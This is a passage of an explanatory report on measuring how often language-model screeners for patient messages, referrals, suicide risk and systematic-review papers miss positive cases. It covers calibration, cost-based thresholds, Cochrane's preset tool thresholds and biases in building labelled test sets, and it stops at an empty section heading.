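# Calibrated confidence and error-rate reporting for language models used in screening and triage

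## Screening decisions and the errors they can make

Screening means quickly and cheaply sorting a large number of cases into the few that need a closer look and the many that do not. Triage puts cases in order of urgency so that the most urgent get attention first. In breast cancer screening, a mammogram is used to identify women who need further tests, and a biopsy then determines which of them have cancer. The mammogram can flag some women who are healthy, since the biopsy will correct those errors, but it must flag nearly all the women who have cancer, because those it misses will not get a biopsy.

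Organisations now use or test language models for this first step in several fields. Clinics want help with their inboxes because patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Referral letters to specialists also need ranking. In *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had five models assign an urgency to 100 invented referrals for eyelid and eye-socket problems. For suicide risk, researchers have tried models on US veterans' clinical notes, in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, and on text that teenagers typed on their phones, in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*. Scientists who write systematic reviews, which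 aim to cover all the evidence on a question, use models to decide which of several thousand papers are relevant. Employers can use models to sort job applications, and public agencies can use them to pick out the benefit claims or complaints that an official should read first.

A language model needs no special training for screening or triage. The operator writes a prompt (a set of instructions), adds the text of one case, and asks for a label or a score. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) prints a complete prompt. It defines four labels: self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. It then gives a few rules, such as going by the most severe sign in the message and choosing the more serious label when two neighbouring ones both seem possible. The patient's message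 comes last. The model returns one label, a confidence of "high", "medium" or "low", and a yes or no on whether the message held too little information. When Zhou and Li added 12 worked examples to the prompt, all six models they tested scored higher on the study's main measure than with none, but with 4 examples, four of the six scored lower.

If the model returns a score instead, the operator also needs a threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as flagged. The screener is the model together with its prompt, settings and threshold. Flagged cases go to a person or a further test, and cleared cases get no further attention. Sometimes the output fits none of the allowed labels. This happened up to 2.7% of the time in Zhou and Li's tests, and they left those cases out of their error rates. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, argue for counting them as flagged,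 since in practice a person would have to look at them.

### A worked example

Suppose a health service receives 100,000 patient messages a year, of which 1,000 are urgent. The urgent messages are the positive cases, the ones the screener is meant to flag. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive, here 1%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of positive cases that the screener flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears. Suppose both are 90%.

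| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Cleared | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The screener flags 900 urgent messages and 9,900 non-urgent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged messages are urgent. A nurse who reviews them all reads twelve messages for every urgent one.

It also misses 100 urgent messages. People report these misses as either of two rates. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, divides the misses by all positive cases, giving 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. It equals one minus the sensitivity. The false omission rate divides the misses by all cleared cases, giving 100 out of 89,200, or about 1 in 890. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. The false omission rate sounds far more reassuring, mostly because urgent messages are rare. Even if the service cleared every message unread, that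 rate would be only 1 in 100.

The dependence on prevalence is easy to see in the formula:

false omission rate = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested screeners on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled every message, and 165 of them (8.25%) described a hazard. At that prevalence, the 90% screener of the example would have a false omission rate of about 1 in 100, and 45% of its flags would be correct. Its sensitivity and specificity would not have changed at all. (In practice those can shift too, when the cases get harder or the patients write differently.)

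### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the screener gets right, which is 90% in the worked example. A screener that cleared every message would be 99% accurate but would miss all 1,000 urgent ones.

Accuracy can also be misleading in real evaluations. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark in which 18 models screened papers for three systematic reviews. On one review, a small model reached 96.17% accuracy without finding any of the 172 relevant papers. Another model found 82 of them but had a lower accuracy, 91.8%, because it also let through 281 irrelevant ones. The second result is more useful for a review because an irrelevant paper takes some reading time at the next stage, while a wrongly rejected one may never be considered again. This is why Madeyski and colleagues call the miss rate "lost evidence".

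The Medicaid messages are an even clearer example. The table below uses counts published by Basu and colleagues. It covers three general-purpose language models, each prompted to put safety first and escalate when in doubt, and a simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies.

| Screener | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Accuracy | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
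| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 162 | 10 | 91.4% | 8.15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 116 | 237 | 82.4% | 6.77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 112 | 252 | 81.8% | 6.61% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 160 | 5 | 1,665 | 16.5% | 2.86% |
| Clearing everything | 0 | 165 | 0 | 91.8% | 8.25% |

Ranking these screeners by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by number of hazards caught. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the four, but clearing every message would have been slightly more accurate. A message it cleared was almost as likely to describe a hazard as a message drawn at random. The word-frequency classifier missed very few hazards, but only because it flagged 91% of the messages, so clinicians would still have to read nearly all of them.

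An accuracy figure alone gives little information about safety. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, a language-processing tool at a California medical group triaged patient messages with 81% accuracy and sped up replies by nearly 17 hours. The faster replies are a gain, but the 81% figure doesn't show how many high-priority messages the tool missed.

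Some results are much better than those on the Medicaid messages. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* (Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues) tested six models on messages to an epilepsy clinic. On the 384 messages where five neurologists all agreed about the urgency, five of the models caught all 13 urgent messages. The sixth caught 9 but had the highest accuracy of the six, 96.9%.

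With only 13 urgent messages, the test gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. For a model that caught all 13, the reported 95% interval runs from 75% to 100%, which is consistent with missing one urgent message in five. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, captures the true rate 95% of the time. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports a larger test at the same hospital group, in which GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent messages among 1,303. The same calculation puts its sensitivity between about 97% and 100%.

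The same model can have very different miss rates in different tests. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests triage for patients who consult a model directly. GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of its urgent cases when the prompt set out the triage task, which is close to the rate in the worked example, but it missed 68% on the Medicaid messages. The prompts, the patients and the definition of a serious case all differed, so the gap has no single explanation. Because a miss rate depends on both the screener and the cases it receives, a service cannot assume that a rate from someone else's test will apply to its own cases.

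### Where the line falls

Many triage schemes have more than two levels of urgency. Under-triage assigns a case a lower level than it needs, and over-triage assigns a higher one. Reducing one tends to increase the other. In *CARE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of urgent misses of any prompted model but over-triaged 39.4% of cases, while Gemini Pro over-triaged only 11.2% and under-triaged 42.8%.

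When messages are sorted into several urgency levels, the miss rate also depends on which labels count as flagged. In Zhou and Li's test, GPT-4o mini gave one of the top two labels to 62 of the 63 messages that should have received one, a miss rate under 2%. But it labelled only 16 of the 26 emergencies as emergencies. It sent the other ten to the queue for review within 24 to 48 hours, which is too long to wait with a suspected stroke. Whether those ten count as misses depends on how fast someone reads that queue.

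The most urgent triage level is usually the rarest, so a model can score well overall with almost no evidence of how it performs on those cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026) report a model that agreed exactly with senior physicians on 90% of cases in a French emergency department. Only 4 of the 657 cases were in the most urgent class, too few to judge the risk of under-triage. The researchers also warn of severe overfitting, since the model was perfect on its training cases but scored only about 0.5 on held-out cases.

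### Why misses stay hidden

When a screener is in daily use, its false alarms are easier to notice than its misses. Staff discover a false alarm as soon as they open the message, and they will complain if there are too many. Because nobody opens a cleared message, some misses come to light only later, when a patient goes to an emergency department or a relative complains, and only if someone connects the event with the earlier message. Basu and colleagues could count Gemini's 162 misses only because physicians had read all 2,000 messages, regardless of how the models had classified them.

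The worked example shows how little the staff can infer from the flagged messages alone. In an ordinary year they read 10,800 flagged messages and find 900 urgent ones. Suppose sensitivity then falls by half, to 45%, perhaps after a change of model. The staff now read 10,350 messages and find 450 urgent ones, while the screener misses 550. They would see almost the same figures, 10,400 messages with 450 urgent ones, if the screener worked as well as ever but patients sent only 500 urgent messages that year. To tell the two cases apart, the staff need to check a sample of the cleared messages or get information about them from some other outside source.

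### What a confidence score can mean

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an output. Scores can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if about 80% of the cases given a score of 0.8 turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score. Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones.

A model can have either quality without the other. A model that gives every message in the worked example a 1% chance of being urgent is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the messages are urgent. But it is useless for screening, because any threshold flags either all of the messages or none. A model that gives 0.03 to every urgent message and 0.02 to every other message is badly calibrated, since messages with a score of 0.03 are certain to be urgent, but a threshold of 0.025 sorts them without error.

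Operators can often fix poor calibration by relabeling the scores or moving the threshold, but these changes don't fix poor discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect separation. Basu and colleagues ran one trained controller at two thresholds. It missed 11 of the 165 hazards and flagged 1,828 of the 2,000 messages at the first, and missed 161 hazards and flagged 10 messages at the second. The area was 0.561 both times because only the threshold had changed. Among the tools in the study with usable scores, none exceeded 0.606, and none reached both 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at any threshold.

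The confidence number is also ambiguous, because it may be the probability that the model's answer is right or the probability that the case is positive. For a cleared message, these two probabilities add up to 100%, so "not urgent, 95% confident" means a 5% chance that the message is urgent, five times the average in the worked example.

Confusing the two can cause large errors even when the scores are calibrated. Suppose the screener in the example attaches a confidence of 0.9 to every answer. It is right 90% of the time, so the score is perfectly calibrated as a probability of being right. But a nurse who reads "urgent, 0.9" as a 90% chance of urgency overestimates that chance by a factor of about eleven, because only 8% of flagged messages are urgent.

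With only two labels and a well-calibrated score for each, an operator can convert one kind of probability into the other by subtraction. This doesn't work with four labels. If a model given Zhou and Li's prompt returns "routine visit" with medium confidence, the remaining doubt may be about whether the patient needs a visit at all or whether the patient needs an ambulance.

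## Deciding in advance how many misses are acceptable

An operator who sees the test results before choosing an acceptable miss rate can usually find a reason to accept them. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in medical testing in *Targeted test evaluation*. They cite an analysis of 126 published studies of diagnostic tests, only 12% of which reported a statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims. They recommend setting the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity before a study starts, and deriving both from what happens to patients when the test is wrong.

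### What to settle before the test

The operator first has to define the condition and the population. For the health service, "urgent" might mean that a clinician must reply the same day, and the population might be all messages from adult patients. The operator also has to decide what role the screener will play and what will happen to cleared cases, and find out how many positive cases the staff miss now.

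The screener's role makes a large difference. Suppose a nurse currently reads all 100,000 messages and fails to recognise 50 of the 1,000 urgent ones, a miss rate of 5%. The table shows the effect of adding the screener from the worked example, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, if the nurse's own miss rate stays at 5%.

| Role of the screener | Messages the nurse reads | Urgent messages missed |
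|---|---|---|
| No screener | 100,000 | 50 |
| Replaces the first reading | 10,800 | 145 |
| Second reader alongside the nurse | 100,000 | 5 to 50 |
| Only orders the queue | 100,000 | 50 |

If the screener replaces the first reading, nobody reads the 100 urgent messages it clears, and the nurse misses another 45 of the 900 it flags. Screening messages before a person reads them can only add misses, unless the shorter queue makes that person more careful.

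As a second reader, the screener can catch urgent messages that the nurse missed, but it saves no reading time. If their errors were unrelated, only 5 urgent messages would get past both. The true number would probably be higher, because vague messages are likely to mislead both. If the screener only orders the queue, it clears no messages, but 100 urgent ones wait behind all the flagged ones, so the service would need to limit the waiting time.

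The nurse's 5% is invented, and a real service would have to measure its own figure by having experts reread a sample of messages. People do make errors in this kind of work. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites evidence that reviewers make errors, most of them minor, in about 15% of the data items they copy from research papers.

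### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

To choose a threshold, the service has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Flagging the case wastes effort only if it is negative, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing it does harm only if it is positive, so the expected cost of clearing is p × C_FN. Flagging costs no more than clearing when

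(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses this rule for language models. Doctors have long used an equivalent rule, published by Pauker and Kassirer in 1980, to decide when to treat a patient. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

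If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag every message with at least a 1% chance of being urgent. Among 100 messages that each have a 1% chance, about one is urgent. Flagging them all produces about 99 false alarms and clearing them all produces about one miss, so at this ratio the two choices are equally good.

We can also use the ratio to choose between screeners. Korevaar and colleagues point out that a triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity can be useful. If such a screener filtered messages before the nurse read them, about 51 urgent messages would be missed in total, almost the same as now, and the nurse would read 30% fewer messages, about 70,300. The 90% screener cuts the reading by 89% but leads to 145 misses. It is the better choice overall if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but the more sensitive screener becomes better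 once the ratio passes about 630.

The rule counts all misses as equally harmful, although a missed stroke is worse than a missed request for an urgent prescription. It also counts the ten-thousandth false alarm as no more harmful than the first, which is wrong if the nurse has time for only 8,000 flagged messages.

Another approach is to set a limit on the false omission rate, as in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026). The limit has to be well below the prevalence, which is 1% in the worked example, or the service could meet it by clearing everything.

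### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The cost rule compares a threshold with a probability, so it can fail if the model's score is not a true probability. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. The rule should therefore flag patients with a 40% chance of disease. But an overconfident model, which pushes its probabilities too far towards 0 or 1, gives these patients a score of 22.9%, so the rule does not flag them.

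The same error would be harmful for the health service. Suppose a model scores 1,000 messages at 0.5% when each has a 2% chance of being urgent. With a threshold of 1%, the service clears them all. It avoids 980 unnecessary readings but misses 20 urgent messages. If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, those 20 misses are as bad as 1,980 false alarms.

Poor calibration is common. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 configurations of six models on short invented descriptions of patients. The models ranked patients well by need for emergency care, but most of their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. This can compensate for systematic errors in the scores if the ranking stays good and the relation between scores and outcomes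 doesn't change.

An operator could also state the cost ratio in the prompt and let the model decide. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini barely responded to them at that setting. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but by less than the stated ratios required.

Older and smaller models do worse. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models the records of 768 patients and asked them to classify each patient's risk of diabetes as high or low. They varied the cost ratio and worded it in three ways. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly to the size of the ratio in both directions. In most of the others,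 a larger number moved the answers the same way whether it weighted misses or false alarms more heavily. These models answered without written reasoning, which may explain part of the difference from the newer ones.

### Who sets the costs

The right cost ratio is a value judgement, so test data cannot determine it. Yamin and colleagues argue that a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public insurer may reasonably prefer different ratios. The patient suffers most from a miss, while false alarms burden staff and other patients in the queue.

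People can also refuse to trade more misses for less reading. At a ratio of 99 to 1, putting the 90% screener in front of the nurse results in less than a quarter of the loss from having the nurse read everything, but it adds 95 missed urgent messages a year. Someone who thinks patients should be no less safe than they are now would reject it, however much reading it saves. The service therefore needs to decide whether it will accept any more misses than it has now, as well as what ratio to use.

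If nobody chooses a ratio for weighting misses against false alarms, the model's default applies. Yamin and colleagues estimated the ratio that best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it reported separately. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models weighted misses more heavily than false alarms, but how much more varied widely between models and reasoning settings. The organisation responsible for missed cases is better placed to choose the ratio, together with its clinicians and patients. It can ask them how many non-urgent messages a nurse should read to find one more urgent one.

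Some groups instead start from a limit on workload or treatment. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of rules for deciding which children with sore throats have a streptococcal infection, which antibiotics can treat. Experts wanted a sensitivity of at least 80–90%, and the researchers wanted no more than 40 antibiotic prescriptions per 100 children. About 35 of every 100 children had the infection. At 85% sensitivity, about 30 of those 35 would be prescribed antibiotics. That left room for 10 prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, which requires a specificity of about 85%. The researchers therefore set the minimum for both sensitivity and specificity at 85%.

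Expert meetings can also set minimum accuracy levels. A 2014 World Health Organization meeting agreed that a tuberculosis screening test should have at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*.

### Cochrane's thresholds

The fullest public example of thresholds set in advance for AI screening tools comes from Cochrane, an international network of researchers that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tests AI tools in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It compares the tools with the usual method, in which two researchers independently screen titles and abstracts, screen full papers, and extract data. The study team can drop a poor tool or add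 a new one without restarting the study, a design they took from drug trials. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and put five more on a reserve list.

Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, lists the conditions for dropping a tool. For screening, either condition in any given row is enough to drop the tool.

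| Measure | Drop if the measured rate is below | Drop if the upper limit of the 95% interval is below |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity (full papers only) | 50% | 60% |

The sensitivity figures come from a survey that Flemyng ran for a month in the summer of 2025 and reports in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (2025). Anyone interested in the subject could answer, and 92 people did. According to slides by Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the lower boundary of 80% is the 25th percentile of the answers, and the upper boundary of 95% is the 75th. About three quarters of respondents therefore expected a sensitivity of at least 80%, and about a quarter expected at least 95%. Flemyng reports that some respondents were confused about what recall and precision meant in the questions.

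The boundaries thus come from what 92 volunteers expected, not from the harm that a missed paper does. Many people would accept AI as long as it didn't change a review's conclusions, but Gartlehner notes in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that no one has measured the risk that it will, which CESAR aims to do. Developers of screening tools have long aimed for 95% recall. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* set out to test whether that target is necessary or sufficient to leave a review unchanged.

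Publishing thresholds lets outsiders see whether they change. Gartlehner's slides from April 2026 and Flemyng's article from June give the same boundaries for screening but different ones for data extraction. For example, the minimum measured sensitivity for extraction rose from 90% to 92%. Fixed thresholds also offer some protection against conflicts of interest. Gartlehner disclosed that RTI International, one of the two institutions named on the slides, owns a stake in the maker of Nested Knowledge, though Gartlehner has no personal ties to either tool.

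Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) still expected findings later in the year, and the University for Continuing Education Krems lists 30 November as the project's end date. No results appear to be public as of early December.

### Dropping bad tools and proving good ones

Suppose a tool finds 45 of the 50 relevant papers in a review. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. The tool stays in the study because the measured rate is above 80% and the interval's upper limit is above 95%, even though its true sensitivity may be below 80%.

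The rule is weaker in smaller tests. If an update has only ten relevant papers, Cochrane would keep a tool that finds eight of them, because the interval reaches about 97%. A tool that misses 30% of relevant papers in the long run would find at least eight of ten about 38% of the time. In a larger test, Cochrane would drop a tool that found 450 of 500 papers, a measured sensitivity of 90%, because its interval would run from about 87% to 92%.

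This is a sensible way to reject hopeless tools early while leaving time to test promising ones further, but it can't show that the remaining tools are good enough. Cochrane calls the 95% boundary a "non-inferiority margin", which could mislead readers because in drug trials the pessimistic end of a treatment's confidence interval normally has to clear such a margin.

To prove that a tool is adequate, Korevaar and colleagues require the lower limit of the interval to be above the minimum. If the minimum is 80%, the tool that found 45 of 50 papers narrowly fails, while one that found 46 would narrowly pass. In the study they describe, none of the rules for sore throats passed. One had a measured sensitivity and specificity above 85%, but its intervals extended below 85%. The epilepsy-clinic models that caught all 13 urgent patient messages would not be ruled out by Cochrane's sensitivity boundaries,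 but the result would not prove 80% sensitivity because the interval starts at 75%.

Proving that a screener is adequate also requires a minimum specificity, since any screener can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything. CESAR has no specificity boundary for titles and abstracts, so a tool that flagged every paper at that stage would cross neither accuracy boundary, though it would save no work.

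Such a proof takes many positive cases. Korevaar and colleagues calculate that researchers need 179 people with the condition to prove a sensitivity of at least 85% for a test expected to reach 92%. At a prevalence of 35%, they would need about 511 children with sore throats to find that many. The health service, where only 1% of messages are urgent, would need about 17,900 randomly drawn messages.

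## Assembling test cases with trustworthy answers

Few evaluations label close to 17,900 cases. Researchers save labour by choosing cases that are easier to obtain and taking the correct answers from whatever source is available. Either shortcut can greatly change the measured miss rate.

### Where the cases come from

The most direct test uses consecutive real cases, such as every message that reaches the service in a given month. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this because it includes unclear cases as well as textbook ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) compares studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Emergency clinicians' scans had a sensitivity of 70% in a study that enrolled patients consecutively and 100% in studies that did not, perhaps because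 the latter left out complex patients and ambiguous scans.

Real records lose this advantage if researchers filter them. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) draws on about 117,600 visits to a children's emergency department, but its main analyses use only 352 visits with fairly complete notes. It also excludes most patients in the most urgent class. The filtered sample suits a study of whether a model's answer changes with the patient's background, but it would not suit an estimate of how often the model misses emergencies.

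Privacy rules keep many researchers from using real messages. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a set of 2,799 patient messages that a small language model wrote and labeled. A high score on such a set shows that a screener can match how another model applies the labels, which may differ from how a nurse applies them.

A more common substitute is the vignette, a short description of an invented or adapted case. Researchers can share vignettes freely and write them for emergencies too rare to appear in a month of messages. But a vignette may contain too little information or too much. Clinicians reviewed two public sets for *ALLMTS* (2026), which presents a system for remote triage, and found too little detail to determine urgency without asking the patient another question. Vignettes taken from hospital notes can contain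 too much, because the notes may already include the doctor's interpretation. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own cases.

Screeners can score lower on vignettes written by clinicians than on real cases. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) compared 45 clinician-written vignettes with 45 taken from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Laypeople, symptom-checker apps and language models all did better on the real posts, with odds of a correct answer 1.5 to 2 times as high. The ranking of the best apps and models also changed, so a service might choose a different model depending on which set it used.

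Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, try to make vignettes reflect real demand. They randomly sampled 50,000 of the 3.2 million assessments that Germany's on-call medical service recorded in a year, grouped similar ones, and made one representative case for each of 514 groups. Each case's weight is the number of assessments in its group, so a screener that mishandles a case with a weight of 500 probably mishandles about 1% of patients. They also kept small groups that consisted entirely of emergencies. However, doctors still need to review the vignettes, and the representative cases contain on average 4.3 more answered questions than the assessments behind them, which may make them easier than real ones.

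When positive cases are rare, a service can also add extra ones to its sample. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* shows that this gives valid estimates if the positive and negative cases all come from one well-defined group of known size. Suppose the health service draws 200 urgent messages and 800 others at random from a year of labelled messages, and the screener flags 180 of the urgent messages and 80 of the others. Sensitivity and specificity are 90%, as before, but 69% of the flags are correct, compared with 8% in real use. The service has to count each urgent message 5 times and each of the others 123.75 times to recover the real figure, which gives 900 correct flags and 9,900 false alarms.

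This design mainly avoids running the test on every case, which takes less effort than labelling when the test is a language model. It reduces labelling only if existing records already identify the urgent cases.

### Why easy cases inflate sensitivity

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 urgent messages describe something unmistakable, such as crushing chest pain, and the other 400 are vague. The screener flags 588 of the first group and 312 of the second, so its overall sensitivity is 90%. A test that used only the unmistakable messages would give a sensitivity of 98%. This is called spectrum bias, and it occurs when the test cases cover only part of the range of messages that the screener will receive and its performance differs across that range.

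The bias is often severe when researchers collect positive and negative cases separately. Pavlou and colleagues explain that the positives then tend to be the sickest patients, which inflates sensitivity, and the negatives the healthiest, which inflates specificity. They cite a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated performance about threefold. Such comparisons usually use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among positive cases divided by the odds among negative ones. The 90% screener has a ratio of 81. Tripling that would make the screener appear to have about 94% sensitivity and specificity, which lowers its apparent miss rate from 10% to 6%.

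A test set for suicide-risk detection made up only of explicit posts would leave out the people a screener is most likely to miss. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a review which found that most methods succeed on explicit statements and fail on indirect ones. It also cites a clinical study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

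Researchers can also introduce the bias while trying to get reliable labels. The epilepsy-clinic results described earlier cover only messages on which all five neurologists agreed. Requiring unanimity makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the messages that were hard for neurologists and may have been hard for the models.

Some tests deliberately use past triage failures. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used real cases that had been reported to regulators because someone had triaged them wrongly, and the symptom checker got 91% of them right. Such a set can show whether a tool repeats known failures, but it can't give the miss rate in ordinary use, and it contains only failures that somebody noticed.

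### Who decides the right answer

The reference standard is the procedure used to determine the right answer for a test case. In triage, it is usually based on what later happened to the patient, what staff decided at the time, or the judgement of an expert panel.

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's reading of the message, and *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* explores them as an alternative check on triage decisions. But good care can prevent the outcome. A patient with a suspected stroke who reaches hospital in time may go home well, which makes the message look harmless in hindsight. Outcomes also take time to appear, so researchers must set a minimum follow-up period. If they build the test cases from the same records, they must remove everything that staff wrote after the triage decision. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a sepsis test in which the record mentions that the patient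 received antibiotics, which gives away the answer.

Past decisions are the easiest source of labels. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 patients and found that none agreed closely enough for autonomous triage. Such a study measures agreement with physicians, who also make mistakes. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, cites a clinic where the urgency grade changed in almost half of cases after the specialist saw the patient. About one in six truly urgent patients had been graded too low based on the referral letter. If those initial grades were used as labels, a screener that copied them would score 100% while missing about one in six urgent patients, and correctly flagging those patients would count as false alarms.

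An expert panel can correct some individual mistakes, but experts often disagree. Roberts had four rheumatologists sort 20 invented referrals into five categories, from "within 1 day" to "within 12 months", without seeing each other's answers or the models'. All four chose the same category for only half the referrals, though they were within one category of each other for 90%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60. For 8 of the 20 referrals, the panel accepted either of two neighbouring categories as correct.

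Hiding the models' answers from the experts matters because people who know a test was positive may search harder for signs of disease. If the screener's output helps decide the label, the screener is partly graded against its own answers, and its accuracy will look too high.

### How wrong labels change the miss rate

Suppose a panel labels all 100,000 messages in the worked example. The screener really flags 900 of the 1,000 urgent messages and 9,900 of the others. The table shows what the service would measure if the panel made various labeling mistakes.

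| The panel's mistakes | Messages labelled urgent | Of these, cleared | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Labels 990 non-urgent messages urgent, at random | 1,990 | 991 | 50% |
| Labels 990 non-urgent messages urgent, all of them flagged by the screener | 1,990 | 100 | 5% |
| Labels 50 of the screener's 100 misses non-urgent | 950 | 50 | 5% |

In the second row, the panel is wrong about only 1% of the non-urgent messages. But non-urgent messages outnumber urgent ones 99 to 1, so nearly half of the "urgent" labels are false. The screener correctly clears most of these mislabelled messages, and each one it clears counts as a miss. In the last two rows, the panel and the screener make the same mistakes, so the measured miss rate is half the true rate. They could easily share mistakes if vague wording misleads both.

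Rereading every message labelled urgent would remove most of the false labels, and in this example that means only 1,990 messages. It would not find urgent messages that the panel had labelled non-urgent, so the service should also have a random sample of the messages labelled non-urgent reread. Relabelling can change results noticeably. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians answered 50 test questions from scratch, and the comparison showed that wrong labels had made the models look less accurate than they were. Rechecking only the cases where the screener and the label disagree would miss the mistakes they share.

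### Reporting disagreement

Some disputes come from unclear definitions, which the service can fix. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) had two oncologists review 50 cases from a benchmark on cancer treatment advice. One agreed with every label and the other with 34. Of the 16 disputed cases, 15 concerned whether the case contained enough information or whether a better treatment was available, so the oncologists may have differed over how strictly to apply the labels.

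Other disputes are harder to remove. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses a large set of doctors' ratings of AI health answers. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between them, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in ratings. About 82% was specific to individual cases, so replacing an unusually strict doctor would have done little to reduce disagreement.

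A single consensus label hides all this. The service can instead publish the label each expert gave before any discussion, as Roberts did, and report separate miss rates for unanimous and disputed cases. Suppose 200 messages each get an urgent label from at least one of three experts, and 120 of them get it from all three. If the screener misses 3 of those 120 and 28 of the other 80, its miss rate is 2.5% on the unanimous messages, 35% on the disputed ones and 15.5% overall. The 2.5% figure alone would not show how the screener handles disputed messages.

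### When only flagged cases get an answer

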